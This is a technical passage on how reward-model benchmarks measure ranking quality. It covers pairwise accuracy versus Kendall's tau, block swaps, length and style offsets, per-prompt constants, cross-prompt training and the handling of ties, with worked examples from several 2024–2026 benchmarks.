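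A prompt with 16 right and 16 wrong responses has 496 pairs, of which 256 contain one right and one wrong response. The other 240 have no correct order under this marking. The dataset therefore detects one kind of block swap very well, because a reward model that puts all wrong responses above all right ones scores 0%, however well it orders the responses within each group. Some published scores are below chance. On the programming tasks, InternLM2-7B-Reward ordered 44% of the pairs correctly, compared with 73% on maths, and a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably scores by length, ordered only 31% correctly. Random error alone can't push accuracy that far below 50% over so many pairs, so the baseline's errors are systematic.

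*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares one right response with three wrong ones on most of its 1,865 prompts. A reward model passes one of these prompts only if it scores the right response above all three wrong ones, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time. These prompts cover five subjects: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. A sixth subject, in which several answers are equally good, has its own scoring rule. Excluding that subject, *EnGRICH* (2026) counts 1,763 prompts and 5,289 pairs.

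Passing a prompt is harder than ordering a pair, but the two scores constrain each other. Let B be the share of prompts passed and A the accuracy over pairs of a right and a wrong response. Each failed prompt contains one, two or three wrongly ordered pairs out of three, so

3A − 2 ≤ B ≤ A

A reward model that orders 95% of the pairs correctly could therefore pass anywhere from 85% to 95% of the prompts. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The prompts are probably harder, but the scoring rule alone could account for up to ten points of such a drop. The best model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.7% over the five subjects, so its pairwise accuracy is between 84.7% and 94.9%. It scored lowest, at 66.3%, on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. *BiArbiter* (2026)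 reports a smaller model that scores 44.4% on that subject and 95.6% on staying on topic.

RewardBench 2 also labels answers only as right or wrong, although some wrong answers contain a subtle factual error and others miss the point of the question. It doesn't rank the three wrong answers to a prompt against each other, so it ignores three of the six pairs among the four answers. A reward model fails a prompt whether it ranks the right answer second or last. A block swap that lifts wrong answers above right ones lowers the score, but so does random error, and readers can't tell the two apart from the published percentage.

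### Four responses that take turns at being best

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether a reward model adapts to what the user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models from a pool of seven generate four responses that differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. A language model from the pool then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which gives 13,164 prompts. The compared responses differ in how well they fit the request, since Zhou and Li checked the maths and code responses for correctness.

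In this design, if a reward model ignores the prompt, its scores for the four responses stay the same when the prompt changes which one is right. It therefore ranks any two responses correctly for prompts where one is better and incorrectly for prompts where the other is. It gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of four 25% of the time, the same as chance. Scoring long answers higher regardless of the prompt can't raise accuracy, though it could on a benchmark where the better answers happen to be longer.

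Zhou and Li found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the models they tested on pairs, got 70.0% of pairs right but picked the best of four responses only 49.2% of the time. They conclude that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to good selection. But we should expect a drop of about this size. If the three unsuitable responses are equally bad and every score contains independent, normally distributed noise, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy will pick the best response about 47% of the time, slightly less often than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did.

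These two numbers also don't rule out a block swap. Suppose two of the four responses are long, and a reward model always scores long responses above short ones but makes no other mistakes. It picks correctly for the two prompts that call for a long response and fails on the other two, so it scores 50%. It orders 8 of the 12 pairs correctly, or 67%. Both figures are close to the best published results. To distinguish this fault from noise, an evaluator would have to check whether the errors mostly favor one kind of response, for example long ones over short ones. RMGAP has the data for this check.

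### Many pairs from one list

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards a full order. It has 842 instructions with about five constraints each, such as a word limit or a required tone. One language model wrote eight responses to each instruction, and annotators or programs checked each response against each constraint. A response beats another if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. So a response that meets constraints 1 and 2 beats one that meets only constraint 1, but it forms no pair with a response that meets only constraint 3. Annotators then reviewed the pairs and kept 71.2% of them.

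On average, 7.1 responses and 10.9 pairs remain per instruction, about half of the possible pairs. Many pairs are probably close in quality, since two responses can be ranked on a single constraint, but the review removed ambiguous pairs. Wen and colleagues also found that responses from stronger language models were harder to rank, probably because they differ less in quality.

The benchmark reports tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. Its chance level is 0. The identity from the first section, rearranged as A = (1 + tau)/2, gives approximate accuracies:

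| Judge | Method | Tau-b | Approximate pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Checking each constraint | 0.755 | 88% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Checking each constraint | 0.609 | 80% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Comparing whole responses | 0.513 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Comparing whole responses | 0.288 | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scoring whole responses | 0.133 | 57% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Scoring whole responses | 0.040 | 52% |

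The conversion is rougher for the first two rows because judges who count constraints often give two responses the same total. Wen and colleagues call Gemini-3-Pro's tau of 0.609 "only a moderate Kendall correlation", but it converts to an accuracy of about 80%, which sounds respectable. The highest accuracy on PPE's human votes, 68.6%, converts to a tau of 0.37, which sounds weak. Skywork's tau of 0.133 looks like almost no skill, but the equivalent accuracy of 57% may look like a modest success to a reader who forgets that guessing gives 50%.

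With several labelled pairs per instruction, an evaluator can look for systematic errors. Fifty of the instructions come from IHEval, a collection in which the developer's standing instructions often conflict with the user's request. The correct order favours the response that obeys the developer. On these instructions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has a tau-b of −0.489, so it orders only about 26% of the pairs correctly. Wen and colleagues found that judges tend to prefer the response that obeys the user. Over all 247 instructions with a system prompt, which is where developers put standing instructions, the same model averages 0.039, close to the zero expected from random scoring. If every instruction counts equally, its average on the other 197 is about 0.17, so the overall average doesn't show that the model mostly reverses the correct order on the IHEval instructions.

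The benchmark would also allow an accuracy curve like those in the last section, where the gap is the number of extra constraints one response meets. A block swap would show up as falling accuracy at wide gaps, provided enough pairs across the blocks passed the dominance rule.

### Minimum and maximum gaps

Two benchmarks from November 2026 explicitly control the gap between paired items, in opposite directions. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge research ideas, most of them extracted from papers. One set of pairs matches an accepted conference paper with a rejected one from the same field, and their average review scores must differ by at least 0.5. In another set, the better paper must have at least twice as many citations as the other, after an adjustment for age. These rules remove the closest pairs, where the labels are least reliable, so a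 reward model's difficulty with close calls affects its score less.

The benchmark also has 549 groups of four ideas with a strict order. In the conference set, each group has one idea each from a strong acceptance, an ordinary acceptance, an ordinary rejection and a strong rejection. Xin and colleagues report both the share of groups where the model picks the best idea, with a chance level of 25%, and the accuracy over all six pairs, with a chance level of 50%. A model that ranked both rejected ideas above both accepted ones, but ordered the ideas within each half correctly, would get four of the six pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 33%. The best model on the conference set, which Xin and colleagues trained, orders 67.8% of separate pairs correctly and the same share of pairs within groups. The best of the 23 systems they compared it with reached 62.8% on separate pairs.

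In a smaller set of 100 pairs, half compare a human's idea with a language model's, and half compare the ideas of two language models. PairRM, a general reward model, agreed with the experts on 78% of the pairs between language models but on only 12% of the pairs with a human idea. With 50 pairs of each kind, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the averages above could easily hide it.

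*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on long reports that AI agents write after searching the web. It only pairs reports whose scores differ by at most 10 points out of 100, or 30 for one of the two sources, and whose lengths are within 10% of each other. This makes the comparisons hard, but it leaves out the wide gaps where a block swap does the most damage. The benchmark could therefore miss a reward model that puts terrible reports above excellent ones but orders similar reports correctly.

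The benchmark has 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. For the groups, Liu and colleagues also report how often a judge gets the exact order. Random guessing would order three reports correctly 1/6 of the time and four reports 1/24 of the time, or 4.2%. A single inversion lowers the exact-order score as much as a complete reversal, so the score gives little information about pairwise accuracy. If a judge gets 30% of the groups of four exactly right, its accuracy over all pairs in those groups could be anywhere from 30% to 88%. With only 33 such groups, each one also changes the score by three percentage points.

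The ranking of the judges changes even within this benchmark. GPT-4.1 beats Gemini-2.5-Flash on pairs, 91.9% to 81.9%, but loses at picking the best of three, 60.1% to 91.3%. The pairs and groups contain different reports, and a judge that reads three long reports at once may do worse for reasons unrelated to the gaps between them.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B appears in the results of five of these benchmarks, so we can put its scores side by side:

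| Benchmark | Published result | Chance level | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, without ties | 84.7% best of four | 25% | 85–95% |
| DeepResearch RewardBench, pairs | 68.1% | 50% | 68% |
| RMGAP | 68.0% | 50% | 68% |
| IF-RewardBench | tau-b 0.133 | 0 | about 57% |
| IdeaRewardBench, conference pairs | 50.4% | 50% | 50% |

The gaps can't explain all of this, because the model does better on research reports, where the builders removed pairs with wide gaps, than on research ideas, where they removed pairs with narrow ones. Subject matters at least as much, and this reward model had no special training in judging research ideas. Wen and colleagues keep the subject closer to constant by comparing three sets of pairs that all test instruction-following. The same model gets 88% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, 63% on IFBench and about 57% on IF-RewardBench. So even for a single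 skill, a reward model's accuracy means little without a description of the pairs.

### What a full order costs

A benchmark with several responses per prompt can test selection directly, measure accuracy at different gaps and reveal whether errors fall between particular groups. The price is more labelling. Comparing every pair among k responses takes k(k−1)/2 judgements. Annotators can manage with fewer if they sort the responses by merging, as in the first section, and fewer still if they only need the best one:

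| Responses | Find the best | Sort by merging, at most | Compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 17 | 28 |
| 32 | 31 | 129 | 496 |

Sorting saves work because it relies on the assumption that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. One wrong judgement can therefore misplace a response relative to several others unnoticed, because annotators never compare those pairs directly. Comparing every pair would reveal contradictory judgements, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people rank five responses faster than they label all ten pairs separately.

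Grading each response by itself is another way to avoid comparisons. PPE's programs grade 32 responses with 32 checks. IF-RewardBench checks eight responses against about five constraints for each instruction. This takes roughly 43 checks, more than the 28 comparisons needed to compare every pair, but each check is simpler than a comparison. The whole benchmark cost about $15,000, or $1.64 for each of its 9,145 pairs.

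The same arithmetic applies to the reward model's computation. A model that scores responses separately needs one score for each, while one that can only compare two at a time may have to compare every pair. For a group of four responses, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the counts as four scores and six comparisons.

Extra pairs from the same prompt add less precision to the average accuracy than pairs from new prompts do. A builder who can label 600 pairs could take one from each of 600 prompts or all six from each of 100. With 100 prompts, a reward model that misjudges one excellent response may get three pairs wrong, so the 600 results are not independent. Labeling all six pairs gives more information about where the errors are, but as *Poolwise* (2026) points out, no comparison within a prompt can reveal a constant that the reward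 model adds to the score of every response to that prompt.

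## Can a reward model be right within groups and wrong between them?

Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly but adds a fixed bonus, b, to every response with some feature, such as bullet points or great length:

score = true quality + b, if the response has the feature
score = true quality, if it doesn't

The bonus b is a group offset. It doesn't affect a pair if both responses have the feature or neither does, because the difference between their scores stays the same. It inverts a pair only if the worse response has the feature, the better one lacks it, and b is larger than the quality gap. Such a reward model orders each group perfectly and makes all its mistakes between groups.

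### What an offset does to accuracy and tau

Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that have the feature. If we draw two responses at random, the chance that exactly one has it is 2p(1−p). Suppose also that the feature has nothing to do with quality, so that in half of these mixed pairs the response with the feature is the worse one. If b exceeds the whole range of quality, the reward model gets every pair in that half wrong, and

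A = 1 − p(1−p)
tau = 1 − 2p(1−p)

When half of the responses have the feature, accuracy is 0.75 and tau is 0.5. When only 1% have it, accuracy is 0.99, but best-of-n selection still returns a response with the feature whenever the n samples include one, however bad that response is.

The result changes if the feature is linked to quality. If the feature marks exactly the worse half of the responses, the reward model misorders every mixed pair, as in the block swap from earlier, and accuracy is about 0.5. If it marks exactly the better half, the bonus doesn't lower accuracy, and would raise it if the reward model also made random errors.

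A smaller offset inverts only the closer pairs. Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with p = 0.5 and the feature again unrelated to quality. For b up to 1, the model gets a share (1−b)² right of the mixed pairs in which the worse response has the feature:

| Offset b | Same group | Mixed, better response has the feature | Mixed, worse response has the feature | All pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
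| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

An offset of 0.2 lowers accuracy by 9 points over all pairs, but by 36 points over pairs where the feature favours the worse response. Plotting accuracy against the quality gap, as in the second section, would not identify the cause. The offset leaves every pair with a gap above 0.2 in the right order, so accuracy rises with the gap, as it does for random error.

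Sorting the pairs by the feature can show that a reward model is right within groups and wrong between them. A model that makes random errors and gets 75% of all pairs right should get about 75% right among both same-group and mixed pairs. The model in the last row has the same overall accuracy, but it gets 100% of same-group pairs right and 50% of mixed ones. Splitting the mixed pairs again by which response has the feature also helps, because an offset between the groups makes those two accuracies differ and random errors don't.

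### Why reward models learn offsets

A reward model can learn an offset because it helps predict the training labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the responses annotators choose are longer than the ones they reject more often than not, and it lists studies that found a link between reward and length, from the first language models trained with RLHF up to 2026. *Patterning in Practice* makes the same point about the preference data behind the Skywork reward models, where surface cues predict which response people chose.

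Suppose people pick the longer response in 60% of pairs. A reward model whose only input is which response is longer fits these labels best with a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for the longer one. It then gets 60% of the pairs right. A model that also uses the content would rely on length less, but a length bonus still improves its fit as long as length predicts some labels that its score for the content doesn't.

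A good fit doesn't rule out an offset either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can exactly represent a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers. If tired annotators favour a format by habit, the reward model learns that habit as if it were quality. It then scores the worse answer higher whenever the habit outweighs the difference the annotators would have seen on reflection. Some users do like headings and bold text, so an offset is an error only relative to a standard that ignores the feature. The tests that follow therefore mostly use factual or checkable answers, where style shouldn't decide which one is right.

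### Length and style in real reward models

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RM-Bench*. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

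Their benchmark repeats this test on 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, maths and code. For most prompts the same language model, GPT-4o, wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so that a reward model couldn't tell them apart by their author's habits. GPT-4o then removed the formatting from each answer to make a plain version, and summarised the plain version to make a concise one. On the pairs of versions described in the last section, three models got these percentages right:

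| Model | Right answer has richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has richer style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The last two models, BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR, have almost the same average and are about equally good when the styles match. But when the richer style moves from the right answer to the wrong one, BTRM-Qwen2-7B loses 56 points and SOLAR gains 12. SOLAR seems to have a small offset in favour of plainer answers.

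We can estimate the size of these offsets if we assume that each score also contains normally distributed noise. BTRM-Qwen2-7B's three accuracies then fit a style bonus somewhat less than twice the average score difference between right and wrong answers. For the Skywork model, the bonus about equals that difference, so its accuracy is close to 50% when style favours the wrong answer. These estimates are rough because the figures mix four subjects. When style favours the wrong answer, the Skywork model's accuracy is only 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code.

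The Skywork model's results also show why the mixed pairs need splitting. The model gets 67.8% of them right on average, only seven points below its accuracy on pairs with the same style, which makes its problem look mild.

More recent tests find the same fault. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on human votes from Chatbot Arena in which the user chose against the response with the richer style. The models agreed with 20.3% to 50.7% of these votes, and four of the five agreed with less than 37%. Such votes probably include more careless ones than usual, because they all go against a common preference, so even an ideal reward model would score below 100%. But careless votes and random errors alone would leave a model near 50%, far above the lowest score of 20.3%.

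The correction removes the offset by changing the weights in the model's last step, which computes the score as a weighted sum of many internal numbers. The method finds the direction in which those numbers change as responses get longer and reduces the weight along it, and it does the same for other features. It chooses which corrections to apply to a new dataset using the responses and their scores, without the labels. The most biased model, RM-Mistral-7B, rose from 20.3% to 56.1% on the votes, and the average gain was 18 points. On the hard pairs from RM-Bench, the five-model average rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

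Removing a style bonus should also lower accuracy on pairs where the better response has the richer style, and a test made only of pairs where style and quality conflict can't show that loss. The method restricts the loss by choosing, for each feature, the strongest correction that keeps the drop in accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit.

Offsets can also be negative. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer (171) and a padded version of the right answer (477). An unbiased reward model should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer is padded. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the ordinary right answers but usually preferred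 the padded ones to the wrong answers. Several newer models sometimes preferred the wrong answer because the right one was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Reward models can also be biased by features other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases, including preferences for exclamation marks and bold text. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

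Not every bias behaves like a constant, though. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length, hedging and answer position by removing single directions from the model's internal numbers, much as *BiasReducer* does. The same approach didn't work for agreement with the user. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had got right without it, the five models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favour agreeing with users who were right.

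### Each prompt as a group

Another result from Fein and colleagues suggests that the groups can also be prompts. With the responses to all RewardBench 2 prompts pooled, the correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate test with 64 responses to each prompt, they measured the correlation within each prompt, and its average size over the five models was 0.10. The two tests use different responses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a pooled correlation can arise if some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores, even if length has no effect among the answers to any one prompt.

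As the first section noted, the usual training method does nothing to prevent such differences between prompts. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let C(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. The reward model

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

fits the labels as well as r does, because C(x) cancels in every training pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

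More detailed labels don't necessarily help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on both the direction and strength of preferences, using signals such as how quickly a person decided. But preference strength also concerns the difference between two scores, so C(x) still cancels if both responses answer the same prompt.

The pairs within prompts are also a tiny part of a pooled list. Take 100 prompts with four responses each. The 400 responses form 79,800 pairs, and only 100 × 6 = 600 of them lie within a prompt. A reward model can therefore order every pair it was trained to order and still have almost any pooled score:

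| Pairs within prompts | Pairs between prompts | Pooled accuracy | Pooled tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | All wrong | 0.008 | −0.985 |
| All right | Half right | 0.504 | 0.008 |
| All wrong | All right | 0.992 | 0.985 |

The first row is the case where every response to prompt 1 is better than every response to prompt 2, and so on down to prompt 100, but the constants put the prompts in reverse order. The second row shows the average result for random, very large constants. The reward model in the third row has a nearly perfect tau, yet best-of-four selection with it would return the worst response to every prompt.

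Real reward models are unlikely to reach these extremes, because a single neural network scores the responses to all the prompts and tends to treat similar prompts alike. Still, when every training pair compares two responses to the same prompt, the labels provide no evidence that a prompt's constant is wrong.

### Where the constant matters and where it cancels

Suppose a reward model gives the four responses to one prompt scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and those to another prompt −1, −2, −3 and −4. A developer who wants good training examples might keep every response that scores above 0. This filter keeps all four responses to the first prompt and none to the second. If the difference between the prompts comes from C(x), the developer has selected prompts rather than responses. Keeping the top two responses to each prompt would avoid the problem. Comparing average rewards across different sets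 of prompts has the same weakness.

The constant doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because all n responses answer the same prompt. It also cancels in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that draws several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each reward. The averages here are 3.5 and −2.5, so both prompts get the same values: 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation within the prompt, which also removes any difference in scale. In methods without this subtraction, the constant can make training noisier, but it doesn't change which policy is best, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. A bonus for length doesn't cancel in any of these methods, because it differs between responses to the same prompt.

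Combining several reward models is less safe. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that if each model has its own C(x), the median or minimum of their scores isn't meaningful. Suppose one of three models scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others. The minimum is then always that model's score, so the other two have no influence. The average would still work for ranking responses to a single prompt, because the offset lowers every response's average equally.

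The remedy in *Helping or Herding?* is to add a small penalty during training:

η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is a small positive number. This pulls the middle of each pair towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also pulls scores towards zero, because it treats disagreement among several scoring heads as a sign of uncertainty and doesn't want arbitrary constants to look like disagreement. But the penalty only sets the constants by convention. If all the responses to one prompt are excellent and all those to another are terrible, it pulls both sets towards the same average.

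### Is there a true order across prompts?

Some would say that the constants can't be wrong because they have no correct values. It's hard to say whether a good poem about autumn is better than a decent proof in geometry, and a language model never has to choose between them. On this view, a pooled tau compares a reward model's ranking with an order that doesn't exist, so evaluators should compute tau for each prompt and average the results.

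People often judge responses to different prompts on one scale. For example, a correct answer to one maths problem is better than a wrong answer to another, at least if the standard is correctness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares Bradley-Terry training with regression, which trains a reward model to predict the ratings that people gave to single responses. These ratings determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, but it is less clear that they determine it correctly, because a top rating for a poem and a top rating for a proof may each mean only that the response is good of its kind.

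The answer probably depends on how the reward model is used. Picking the best of n responses doesn't require a common scale, but filtering data does, because asking whether a response is good enough only makes sense on such a scale.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that responses to different prompts share a common scale. They require a reward model to put any two responses in the true order, whether or not the prompts match, and see no theoretical reason to train only on pairs from the same prompt. They also argue that pairs from different prompts get more accurate labels.

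Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to label a pair correctly when the quality gap is large. If responses to one prompt are all of similar quality, many labels will be wrong. Responses to different prompts also differ because some prompts get better answers than others, so the average gap between them is at least as large. Sun and colleagues calculate that 67.5% of labels on same-prompt pairs are correct if quality is normally distributed and annotators have a certain reliability. If the average quality of prompts varies as much as quality within a prompt does, the variance of the gap doubles, and they calculate that 72.5% of labels on cross-prompt pairs would be correct.

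However, if nearly every answer to one prompt beats nearly every answer to another, annotators' labels will almost always be correct but will reveal little about which answer to either prompt is best. A related result in the same paper is that score differences are hard to estimate when one response wins almost every time, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

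The experiments by Sun and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence than their theorem. They used six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In place of an annotator, they used an existing reward model with added errors to label 40,000 pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to random prompts. They trained reward models on each set of labels, used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and scored the picks with the existing reward model. The picks scored higher when the reward models had been trained on cross-prompt labels.

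They then varied the quality gap within prompts. The existing reward model scored ten responses to each prompt, and they built same-prompt pairs from either the two middle responses or the best and the worst. With the middle responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt training helped a great deal. With the best and the worst, cross-prompt training helped less but did no clear harm. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs had gaps about as small as the middle pairs did, so the middle pairs are probably closer to ordinary practice. A shorter version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

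These results show that cross-prompt labels can improve the order within prompts, but not whether people could supply such labels. The simulated annotator has a score for every response, so it can compare a recipe with a legal opinion as easily as two recipes. The error model also assumes that only the quality gap affects how hard a pair is to label, whether or not the prompts match. If the existing reward model learned from same-prompt pairs, as most do, its order across prompts depends partly on arbitrary constants. The test wouldn't reveal this, because best-of-500 selection compares only answers to the same prompt.

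### A model that needs both orders

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses one score that has to give the right order both within groups and between them. V0 uses a policy's record on 256 other problems to predict the chance that the policy will solve a given problem, rather than scoring a response the policy has already written. The groups are versions of a policy saved at different points in its training. Within a version, V0 must rank problems by difficulty, so that developers can decide how many responses to draw for each. Between versions, it must predict which one is more likely to solve the same problem, which is useful for sending a user's request to the cheapest language model that can handle it.

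Zhang and colleagues report accuracy within versions and between versions separately. Within a version, they use the area under the curve (AUC), which is pairwise accuracy on pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, with ties counting half. Between versions, they use accuracy on pairs that compare two versions on the same problem. They explain that either score alone could be misleading. A model that learned only how strong each version is would do well between versions, but it would give every problem the same score within a version, for an AUC of 0.5. A model that judged only the difficulty of problems would do well within versions but would give two versions the same score on the same problem.

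For one policy, a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | AUC within versions | Accuracy between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the previous pass through the data | 0.835 | 0.419 |
| Prediction model retrained from scratch at every step | 0.757 | 0.876 |
| V0 | 0.913 | 0.940 |

The first method is fairly accurate within groups and worse than chance between them. Old success rates still show which problems are hard, but they lag behind the policy's progress. Ties may partly explain why the between-group accuracy is below 0.5, since two versions close together in training can share the same old success rate.

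The training of V0 runs into the same free constant as before. One part of it compares a solved and an unsolved problem from the same version with the Bradley-Terry formula, and Zhang and colleagues prove that any constant for the version cancels. They therefore add a second part, which compares the predicted chance of success with the actual success rate and so fixes the level. In a separate experiment, they tried different combinations:

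| Training | AUC within versions | Accuracy between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking within versions only | 0.578 | 0.611 |
| Ranking within and between versions | 0.621 | 0.848 |
| Success rates only | 0.686 | 0.783 |
| Ranking within versions and success rates | 0.705 | 0.839 |

The free constant can explain why ranking within versions led to poor accuracy between them, but not why the AUC within versions was also poor. Zhang and colleagues attributed that to overfitting, meaning that the model fitted its training examples too closely.

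V0's high AUC of 0.913 also depends partly on test problems that appeared in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on new problems, its AUC within versions fell to 0.710, while its accuracy between versions was still 0.895.

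## What do ties and unreliable labels do to the two measures?

The identity tau = 2A − 1 holds only if every pair is either correctly ordered or inverted and evaluators know the true order. In practice, reward models give some responses equal scores, people find some responses equally good, and some labels are wrong.

### Equal scores from the reward model

Suppose the true order has no ties, but the reward model gives equal scores to the two responses in T of the pairs. As before, C is the number of pairs in the right order and Inv the number of inversions. Statisticians have several ways to handle the tied pairs. Kendall's original coefficient, now called tau-a, keeps them in the denominator. Tau-b, which Kendall added in 1945, keeps them in only half of it. Gamma, a coefficient by the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal, drops them altogether:

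tau-a = (C − Inv) / (C + Inv + T)

tau-b = (C − Inv) / √((C + Inv)(C + Inv + T))

gamma = (C − Inv) / (C + Inv)

If the true order has ties too, tau-a still divides by the number of all pairs, and gamma still leaves out every tied pair. Tau-b then multiplies the number of pairs the model doesn't tie by the number the true order doesn't tie, and divides by the square root of that product.

Accuracy also has three versions. An evaluator can count a tie as an error, give it half credit, or exclude it. Take six responses, which form 15 pairs, and four scorers:

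- The fine scorer gives six different scores but swaps each odd-numbered response with the next one.
- The coarse scorer gives the two best responses a 3, the next two a 2 and the last two a 1.
- The near-constant scorer gives the worst response a 6 and all the others a 7.
- The constant scorer gives everything a 7.

| Scorer | Right / inverted / tied | Tau-a | Tau-b | Gamma | A, tie is an error | A, half credit | A, ties excluded |
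|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 12 / 3 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coarse | 12 / 0 / 3 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Near-constant | 5 / 0 / 10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0 / 0 / 15 | 0.00 | undefined | undefined | 0.00 | 0.50 | undefined |

The near-constant scorer gets anything from 0.33 to a perfect 1.00, depending on the measure. Gamma and accuracy without ties rank it above the fine scorer, even though it gives the best and fifth-best responses the same score.

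When there are ties, doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 gives a different coefficient depending on how ties are counted. Giving them half credit yields tau-a, leaving them out yields gamma, and counting them as errors yields a coefficient that penalises a tie as heavily as an inversion. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the yearly translation competition used the last of these from 2010 to 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020. It used gamma's formula in 2013, the half-credit version from 2014 to 2016, and tau-b in 2021 and 2022.

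Half credit seems the most sensible rule for a reward model that will pick answers, since it equals the accuracy expected from breaking ties at random. In the example, best-of-six selection returns the second-best response with the fine scorer, one of the two best with the coarse one, and any of the five best with the near-constant one. The average ranks are 2, 1.5 and 3, and half credit puts the three scorers in the same order. Malik and colleagues apply the same idea to language models that rate each of four responses from 1 to 10, because these judges often gave several responses the same rating. If the right response shares the top rating with one other, the judge gets 0.5 points, and if all four ratings are equal, it gets 0.25.

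Evaluators who average tau over many lists usually leave out the lists where it is undefined, so a scorer can raise its average by giving equal scores wherever the comparison is hard. Deutsch and colleagues tested this by rounding the scores of Metric-X, a program that grades translations, into a few equal-width buckets. Its average tau-b rose by a wide margin because many of the difficult source texts were left out. A similar effect had already occurred in the 2022 results, where a program called MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270. MaTESe's average covered 773 source texts, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296.

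### Responses that are equally good

Ties in the true order are common when the responses are good. In the English-to-German data from 2022, human experts gave equal scores to 53% of translation pairs, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Deutsch and colleagues argue that a scorer should get credit for predicting such ties, and they define accuracy as the share of all pairs that the scorer correctly orders or ties.

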